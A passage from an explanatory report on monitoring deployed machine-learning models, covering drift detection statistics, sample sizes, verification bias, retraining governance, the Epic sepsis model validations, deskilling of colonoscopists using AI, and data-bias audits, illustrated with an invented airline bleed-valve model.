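*w* is ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.693 if the model missed the fault and ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.021 if it caught it. The score cannot fall below zero, so years of good results do not offset later misses. With an alarm level of 3, five misses among 25 faulty valves would trigger an alarm, but five spread evenly over 250 would not, because the catches between misses bring the score back to zero. A lower alarm level would find drift sooner but produce more false alarms.

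### Comparing new inputs with old ones

When confirmed answers are missing, the airline can compare recent inputs with the training inputs. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves.

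Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. Analysts sort the inputs or scores into bands and compare the share in each band at training, *p*<sub>i</sub>, with the recent share, *q*<sub>i</sub>:

PSI = Σ (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) × ln(*q*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>i</sub>)

If four pressure bands each held 25% of the training readings and now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of current readings, the population stability index is 0.23. Under a rule of thumb from 1994, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs to be rebuilt.

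*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule handles sample size badly. In simulated samples of 50 cases in ten bands, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials although nothing had changed. With a real, moderate shift (a true index of 0.1), it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. The larger samples gave the more accurate reading, but a user who followed the rule would still decide whether to rebuild the model mostly by how many cases she had.

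Formal tests have a different problem, because in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports significant chi-square results for most of its comparisons despite small effect sizes. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any band's share has changed by more than a tolerance the organisation picks beforehand, such as five percentage points.

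Even a well-chosen tolerance concerns the inputs, and the airline cares about the advice. Take a very simple model that defers the inspection of every valve with steady pressure and flags every valve with fluctuating pressure. At approval, 1% of the steady valves and 30% of the fluctuating ones go on to fail. For 1,000 valves:

| Situation | Steady | Fluctuating | PSI | Wrong deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
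| At approval | 900 | 100 | 0 | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| More valves fluctuate | 700 | 300 | 0.27 | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| New seal, 3% of steady valves fail | 900 | 100 | 0 | 27 of 900 (3%) |

In the second row, the index is high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, but deferrals are as safe as before. In the third row, wrong deferrals have tripled, but the index is zero.

The same thing happens in more realistic settings. In a simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, also reports that many shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

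### The sample-size problem

Confirmed answers are therefore hard to replace, and the airline needs a surprising number of them. Suppose it wants to detect a rise in missed faults from 2% (*p*<sub>0</sub>) to 4% (*p*<sub>1</sub>). It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula for a one-sided test:

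*N* = [(*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for the 80% chance of detection. Then:

*N* = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 390

The airline would expect about 8 misses among 390 faulty valves if the miss rate had not changed and about 16 if it had doubled, and would raise the alarm at 13. If it confirms five faulty valves a month, finding 390 takes six and a half years. A correction that NIST also gives adds 50 faulty valves, which take another ten months to find. The formula is an approximation that needs at least five expected misses, and this sample meets that requirement (390 × 0.02 = 7.8). Since only 2% of all valves are faulty, someone would have to determine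 the condition of about 19,500 valves to find 390 faulty ones.

Drift is harder to detect in a model with a low miss rate. If the miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the airline would need only 69 faulty valves, or about 14 months of data, to detect the change.

A yearly review would cover only 60 faulty valves. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, reviewers could raise the alarm only at four or more misses, and they would then detect a doubling of the miss rate from 2% to 4% about 22% of the time. An airline can set its threshold and evaluation period in advance, as EASA requires, and still usually fail to detect drift of this size.

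A model can go a year without any misses even if its miss rate has risen. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* faulty valves is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the "rule of three" for a 95% upper bound. For 60 faulty valves the bound is 5%, so the rate could have more than doubled from 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule would also help assessors who are tempted to rate a new model's risk as "improbable" because they know of no case where the event happened.

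### Deferred inspections and missing answers

These calculations assume that the airline learns about the faults the model misses, but engineers who follow the model's advice will not find many of them. In the invented test of 2,000 valves, they would open the 134 flagged valves and find 36 faults. They would leave the other 1,866 closed, including the 4 faulty ones. Every fault on record would be one that the model flagged, so its catch rate would appear to be 100%. If drift then cut the true rate to 70%, engineers would find 28 faults, and the recorded rate would still be 100%. The only visible change would be a fall in the number of faults found, which a manager could take as a sign of healthier valves.

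Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because a test result affects who gets the definitive examination. Some missed valves will eventually fail in flight or turn up at a later inspection, but this evidence is late and incomplete. Even the earliest answer takes 50 flights, because the estimate covers that period. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that received immediate answers raised the alarm soon after performance began to fall. When answers arrived a week late, it lagged by several steps, and when they arrived months to years late, it never raised the alarm before the simulation ended.

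Acting on a correct warning can also make it look wrong. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients and this keeps some of them well, the records will show correct warnings as false alarms. Similarly, an engineer who replaces a flagged valve will not learn whether it would have failed unless a workshop tests the old valve.

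One answer is to make some decisions at random, with known probabilities, and weight each result by the inverse of its probability. If engineers open one deferred valve in 20 at random, each fault they find in those valves counts as 20. An organisation can also estimate the probabilities from past decisions, but then every kind of case must have had some chance of each decision. Feng and colleagues point out that the more accurate the model is, the more likely this condition is to fail.

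In simulations comparing the monitoring methods, a chart that ignored the effect of the model's advice was sometimes the fastest to detect drift and sometimes among the slowest. Random decisions sped up detection only when the drift affected the option that doctors otherwise chose less often. At the airline, the less common choice is to open a valve that the model has passed as sound, so random inspections should speed up detection there.

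The missing answers can also make the next model worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops in which training data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. If the airline's database lists every deferred valve as "no fault found", a model retrained on those records will learn to treat the old model's mistakes as correct.

### Estimating accuracy without answers

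Several methods aim to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses the model's confidence. The bleed-valve model was right about 1,898 of its 2,000 test valves, or 94.9%. The developers would find the level that the model's confidence exceeded for 94.9% of those valves. If its confidence exceeds the same level for only 90% of next year's valves, the estimated accuracy is 90%. On image and language benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

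Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Accuracy depends on P(*y*|*x*), and unlabelled data contain only *x*, so any estimate must assume something about how *x* and *y* are related. The second row of the table above shows how much this assumption can matter. The airline sees that 300 valves in 1,000 now fluctuate, up from 100. If this is covariate shift, 7 of the 700 deferrals (1%) are wrong. If it is label shift, the same readings imply that about 326 valves are faulty and about 75 of the 700 deferrals (11%) are wrong.

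*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a different assumption, allowing the labels to change together with a few of the inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes a theorem on harmful shifts that its own test has little power to detect. For the new seal, the confidence method could fail completely, because similar readings produce similar confidence whether or not the valve is sound. The airline can use such estimates to decide where to inspect first, but should not treat them as proof that deferrals remain safe.

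### After an alarm

A monitor that runs often will also raise false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 12 independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. If the airline tests 22 inputs separately, and they vary independently, the chance is 68% every month. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a PSI above 0.25 for the patient's presenting complaint in all but one quarter of six years. Staff who get alarms this often soon stop reading them.

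Sequential methods set their limits to control the total chance of a false alarm over a whole monitoring period, but stricter limits slow detection. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues held that chance at 10% over 4,000 time points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests specifically for a rise in expected loss, so harmless shifts should cause fewer alarms.

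The cause of an alarm matters more than its size. A jump in pressure readings could result from a hot summer, the new seal or a faulty sensor. To estimate current performance, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the observed change on older data with known answers, treating population changes and data faults separately. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved their estimates.

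The safest immediate response is fallback to the fixed inspection schedule, which doesn't require knowing the cause. If the new seal is responsible, a restriction is less disruptive, because the airline can suspend deferrals only for valves that have it. Retraining takes longest because it needs confirmed failures under the new conditions. At five a month, collecting 40 would take at least eight months.

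Sadeghian and colleagues tested a procedure that retrains a model only when a detector has signalled drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise, it alerts staff and keeps the current model. A retrained model must pass two stages of testing on live cases, and if it fails, the procedure restores the old one.

Results from 13 data streams were mixed. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often did best, though no difference in rank was significant. At higher penalties, the procedure beat three simpler policies at once on only four streams. When the penalty for one retraining was no greater than that for one prediction error, removing the staged tests improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams. This is an argument against elaborate testing where errors do little harm. However, the study weighted all errors equally, and a wrong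 deferral can be far more serious than a needless inspection.

### Retraining as a managed change

A retrained model is a new component, even if its interface looks the same. Software engineers call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini (2025) cite in *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*. Suppose the old model missed 4 of 40 faulty valves and the new one misses 3, all of which the old one caught. The miss rate has fallen, but engineers who had learned which kinds of fault the old model missed would now check the wrong valves.

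The airline should therefore put each retrained model through its management of change process. The reviewers need a score on fresh test data, because a developer who tries many versions on the same 2,000 histories will eventually find one that scores well by luck. They also need separate results for each route and valve type, a revised operational design domain, new planted cases for the engineers, and a way to restore the previous version.

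Whether a regulator must approve the change again depends on the system's purpose, the risk and the legal route, according to Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" can change a system's classification. In the US, the FDA lets medical device manufacturers specify future modifications in a predetermined change control plan. Updating a model continuously would avoid separate releases, but Dolin and colleagues object that it complicates version control and makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

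### Getting more evidence

Random audit inspections deal with missing answers most directly. If 3% of deferrals are now wrong because of the new seal, opening 100 deferred valves at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault (the rule of three in reverse). Detecting a small change, such as a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, would take about 4,000 openings with the same error rates as before.

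The airline can use its inspections better by sampling unevenly. It might open one in five deferred valves with a new part number and one in 50 of the rest, then count each fault in the first group as 5 and each fault in the second as 50. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases about which a model is least certain. That is efficient, but it would miss confident mistakes, so some of the sample should stay random. Re-running the model on a fixed set of old valves can't replace inspecting new ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly argues that fixed cases can reveal a change in an AI judge that checks clinical systems, but not whether the judge is still reliable on current patients.

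Running the old and new models in parallel makes retraining easier to assess. If the airline tested them on different valves, it would need about 900 faulty valves per model to tell a 2% miss rate from 4%. If it tested both on the same valves, it would need roughly 300, provided the worse model misses every fault that the better one misses, because only the faulty valves on which the models disagree help to compare their miss rates. Engineers can also open the valves on which the models disagree. Parallel running does not reveal faults that both models miss.

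Pooling data would shorten the wait. Twenty similar airlines that each confirm five faulty valves a month would reach 390 in about four months. They would need a common definition of a miss, and a specification from the German standards body DIN (2025) on goals, methods and metrics for monitoring AI systems in operation may be a starting point. Pooling can hide a problem at one airline, though. If one airline's miss rate rises from 2% to 22% while the others stay at 2%, the pooled rate rises only to 3%, so each airline still needs its own chart.

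*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests a shared service of this kind for medical imaging. It uses CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI reports a finding. But the charts track the AI's outputs rather than confirmed diagnoses, so a real increase in disease could also trigger an alarm.

Some organisations will not be able to collect enough evidence by any of these routes. For systems that nobody can monitor, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses, under which approval expires after a short period unless the system passes validation again. The airline could use such a clause to make the bleed-valve model's permission to defer inspections lapse every year.

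## Measurements of deployed models and their users

The earlier examples used invented miss rates for the model and the engineers. Some organisations have measured such rates in real use. Most of the published data come from hospitals, where staff record diagnoses electronically and often confirm them within days. In aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation warns about drift and about moving models between airports, but gives no measurements to support these warnings.

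### A sepsis model that did not suit the hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

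The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the others, according to Patient Safety Solutions. In 1,000 stays, that would mean 23 correct alerts, 158 false ones and 47 missed cases.

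Drift probably doesn't explain the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy, because the study covered a single ten-month period and nobody had shown that the model ever worked well at Michigan. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accept that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but object that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so she may learn little from a high score after the order.

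The bleed-valve supplier could cause the same confusion by counting a valve as failed whenever a mechanic replaced it, while the airline counts only valves that its workshop finds sticking. Once both use the same definition, the timing of the loss helps to separate poor fit from drift. Suppose the supplier's test found that the model catches 90% of faulty valves:

| Airline's first six months | Airline's third year | Likely explanation |
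|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | The model never suited the airline |
| 90% | 70% | Drift |
| Not measured | 70% | Either |

Local validation before use would have exposed the poor fit, whereas only monitoring could have found the drift. An airline that never measured its own starting point cannot tell which problem it has. (With five confirmed faulty valves a month, a six-month figure would be rough.)

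*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations of Epic's first sepsis model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Good performance at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well at another.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The old version ran silently alongside it, so both scored the same patients. The new version's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84.

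The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the new version would catch 60% of the cases in the analysis:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

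Thresholds differed greatly between sites, even though every site had tuned the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model performed better at sites where a larger share of sepsis cases began before or soon after patients arrived. At Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complex patients, over half the cases began after patients left the emergency department.

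The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the new model's scores for such patients, so the researchers excluded them. A hospital still has to treat them. If they were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699), not 60%. An airline should likewise ask how many of the airline's faulty valves a supplier left out of the test.

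Even with the new version, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the workload but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The alerts may also have affected the sepsis labels used to evaluate them. The study counted an infection as suspected only when staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then be recorded as a case that the model predicted correctly. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. The sites had also already been using the old version's alerts, so the change for doctors was small.

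The principle of local validation applies in other sectors, but a hospital can do it much faster than the hypothetical airline. Michigan recorded 2,552 stays with sepsis in the ten months of the first study. The airline confirms 60 faulty valves a year and would need more than 42 years to reach that number of cases, so it would have to rely more on parallel running, random inspections and data shared with other airlines.

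### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how models age by replaying past data instead of following live systems. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, the prices of 11 stocks, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four common types of model on each dataset, making 128 combinations.

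In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it again after a randomly chosen delay. They then compared the two errors:

relative error = error after the delay ÷ error at training

A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well as it did when new. The researchers found degradation in 91% of the combinations, even though they had selected datasets without abrupt changes and models that performed well at first.

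Some models deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a simple linear model remained accurate despite the same changes in the data. A model that is accurate in its first year may therefore degrade in its second, and an airline that changes the type of model when it retrains may need a different review interval.

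In other cases, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew. A manager who watches only the average could miss this. For example, a delay model might still be off by about ten minutes on a typical day but by two hours on the worst days.

The 91% counts combinations that lost accuracy, not how much each one lost, and it comes from simulations in which nobody retrained the model or noticed a problem. It therefore does not mean that nine in ten models in service have become unsafe. Almost half of the datasets came from aviation, but flight delays are much easier to monitor than deferred valves because the airline learns the actual delay the same day.

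### Drift detectors at the start of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large, sudden change in hospital data, which researchers used to test detectors that compare new data with old. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. A model checked each image for 14 kinds of finding. From March 2020, many more patients had the lung changes typical of COVID-19, and fewer came in for other reasons.

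The main detector first used a neural network to compress each image into 512 numbers, then added the 14 scores from the diagnostic model. Finally, a statistical test compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

The detector signalled drift during the first wave, after a delay, but the diagnostic model's AUC hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can detect a change in patients, but not whether it would detect a harmful loss in accuracy, because the AUC showed no such loss. The AUC was averaged over 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19 itself, so it could have hidden a loss in accuracy. In simulated changes, the scores for individual findings moved more than the average did.

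Kore and colleagues argue that such an alarm is useful even when measured accuracy is stable, because the sample used to measure it may be out of date. For example, the bleed-valve model described earlier missed 5% of failures on most routes and 45% on desert routes, or 10% overall, because one failure in eight happened in the desert. If the airline moves aircraft until half of the failures happen there, the overall miss rate rises to 25%. Auditors who keep sampling valves in the old proportions will still measure 10%, and an alarm about the changed inputs would prompt them to update their sample.

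However, the detectors were more sensitive to some changes in the patient population than to others. In samples of 4,000 images, the combined detector detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of the recent sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the added patients were over 65. When they added men, it detected the change at 40% with 4,000 images and never with 500. A small hospital could wait months for enough scans. The researchers also did not correct for repeated testing, which makes some false alarms likely.

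Radiologists could see the new pattern in the images. When staff notice a change like this, their report to the safety office may give an earlier warning than a detector.

More recent work has moved closer to live use. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) mentions a group of monitors for real-time checks on an AI that detects bleeding inside the skull. It also cites health care guidance that ties monitoring to a planned response.

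### How common monitoring is

Published descriptions of normal practice do not agree well. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Vela and colleagues describe a common assumption that a trained model needs no further updates. Kore and colleagues, by contrast, write that monitoring the performance of clinical AI is common, though monitoring its inputs is less so. These statements concern different activities, and none gives a percentage.

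Requiring only that a monitor exists is also a low standard. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often choose alarm limits by personal judgement, such as a change of more than ten per cent in one type of account, and record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes. If an airline engineer does this and then leaves, nobody may know why the limit is there or whether the new routes have made it useless. An auditor should ask for the reason behind each limit as well as the limit itself.

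Measurement exposed a fault in the sepsis model, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version when Michigan published its results. Epic's replacement addressed several of the known problems. In August 2025, three years after the replacement's release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them had it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. None of the studies described here documents a live monitor that caught a fault before it could harm someone. Such successes may well happen and go unpublished, since an organisation that retrains a model has little reason to write a paper about it.

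### Detection without AI after AI arrives

A model can stay the same while its users change. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems are meant to raise this rate by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system:

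| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The table also shows that doctors with AI did no better than they had done without it before its introduction. A hospital that looked only at the period after the introduction would still conclude that AI had raised detection by almost three points. If using AI lowers unaided performance, a trial that makes the common comparison between AI-on and AI-off days will overstate the benefit. An airline should therefore test its engineers before it introduces the model.

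The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Total examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients and the pace of work may both have changed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that workload or tiredness could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

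The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did 27% of the later unaided examinations but account for about two thirds of the shortfall. With so few people, the difference probably reflects individual doctors or chance more than sex. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, as one would expect if some of those centres had happened to have a good first period.

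The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for patients, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The data justify concern and further trials, but they are not enough to estimate how much skill users lose from using AI.

### Replications and rebuttals

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, between November 2021 and June 2025. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

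| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their rate after removal, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before. Three of the experienced doctors did better after the AI was removed, and three did worse.

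This does not directly contradict the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had given up the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, an author of the Polish study, suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is removed. The trial could also have missed a moderate effect. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining experience, which could have offset a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

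A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed one centre in Japan for three years. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection rates without AI did not decline in more than 4,700 matched examinations, and that doctors with high initial rates improved. The study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was worst among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

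*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It attributes this to the AI drawing attention to small, harmless growths. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients could also be responsible, even after matching. Still, the letter gives a good reason to check what people find as well as how often they find something.

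There is even less evidence about people who learn the job with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with it performed better examinations later, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and calls the effect on later unaided work the priority for future research.

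### Skill and reliance

Not every loss of practice is harmful. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this unsafe when an organisation fails to preserve the skills staff need if the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

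The invented airline could combine this recommendation with its planted errors by having the safety office give engineers some pressure charts with no advice and other, equally difficult charts with the wrong advice to defer. If engineers recognise 80% of the sticking valves without advice but only 50% when advised to defer, they can still read the charts but are relying too much on the model. If they recognise 50% in both cases, the problem is their chart reading. To tell whether the model caused that problem, the airline needs a measurement of how well they read charts before the model was introduced.

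The controls also differ. A display that makes engineers enter their own judgement first may reduce overreliance, but it will not help an engineer who can no longer recognise a sticking valve. That engineer needs practice on charts with known answers.

### Cause and unrecorded harm

A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of a model from other changes between them. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, and then swap. An airline with several maintenance bases could do something similar by introducing the model at the bases in random order. If unaided chart reading worsens at each base soon after it receives the model, but not at the bases still waiting, the model is the likely cause.

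Missing records are harder to deal with. The sepsis study could include only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it left out those whose sepsis nobody recognised, the patients a warning would have helped most. It was also not designed to measure deaths. In colonoscopy, nobody knows which patients went home with an adenoma the doctor missed, and a resulting cancer may take years to appear. None of the five trials of less experienced doctors measured such cancers.

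## Audits of data bias and data governance

Missing records distort a model and the conclusions of people who study it, because developers can train only on recorded data. A data audit can find some of these gaps before the model enters service and harms anyone.

### Five forms of data bias

The term data bias covers several faults that need different remedies:

| Form | Bleed-valve example | How to find it |
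|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | No histories from desert routes | Compare the data with the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Unrepresentative selection | Most histories come from airlines with unusually good maintenance | Compare the proportions with those in the airline's own fleet |
| Faulty measurement | One type of sensor reads low in the cold | Test the sensors against a reference instrument |
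| Wrong labels | A workshop records a valve as failed when only its wiring was faulty | Have someone re-examine a sample |
| Poor proxy | The label is "mechanic replaced the valve", which depends partly on spare parts | Ask what the label really measures |

Collecting more data can fix the first two but does little for the other three, because a model trained on a larger dataset with the same fault only reproduces the fault more precisely.

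Wrong labels do the most damage when failures are rare. In the invented test, 40 of 2,000 valves failed and the model flagged 36 of them. Suppose the workshop had also recorded 1% of the sound valves, about 20, as failed. The model flags about one sound valve in 20, so it would have flagged about one of these. It would then appear to have caught 37 of 60 failures, or 62%, instead of 90%. An error rate of 1% is not unusual. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

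### Unfairness and poor coverage

"Bias" can also mean unfairness to people, which EASA treats separately. Its concept paper covers gaps and errors in data under learning assurance, the engineering part of the scheme, and puts questions about fairness in the ethics assessment. EASA's November 2025 slides, which ICAO published, also list "unfair bias avoidance" alongside privacy and the risk of de-skilling.

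Separating discrimination against people from other kinds of data bias helps an airline when its data describes parts such as valves, because only the other kinds apply. Without this distinction, a team may rule out data bias altogether, as the power-grid project did.

The two meanings of bias overlap when people are part of the operating conditions. EASA's data requirements cite accents in language software as an example. If a system that transcribes air traffic instructions often mistranscribes controllers with a particular accent, it is unfair to them and dangerous for the aircraft they direct. An ethics team working alone might miss the danger, and an engineering team might not treat accents as an operating condition.

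### What audits have found

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of a proxy. It examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, using the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a proxy for need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

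The software did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own label would not have revealed the problem. The auditors discovered it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed how ill the patients were. The bleed-valve supplier's label has the same weakness if it counts replaced valves. A base with plenty of spares replaces valves early, so the model could learn which bases are well stocked.

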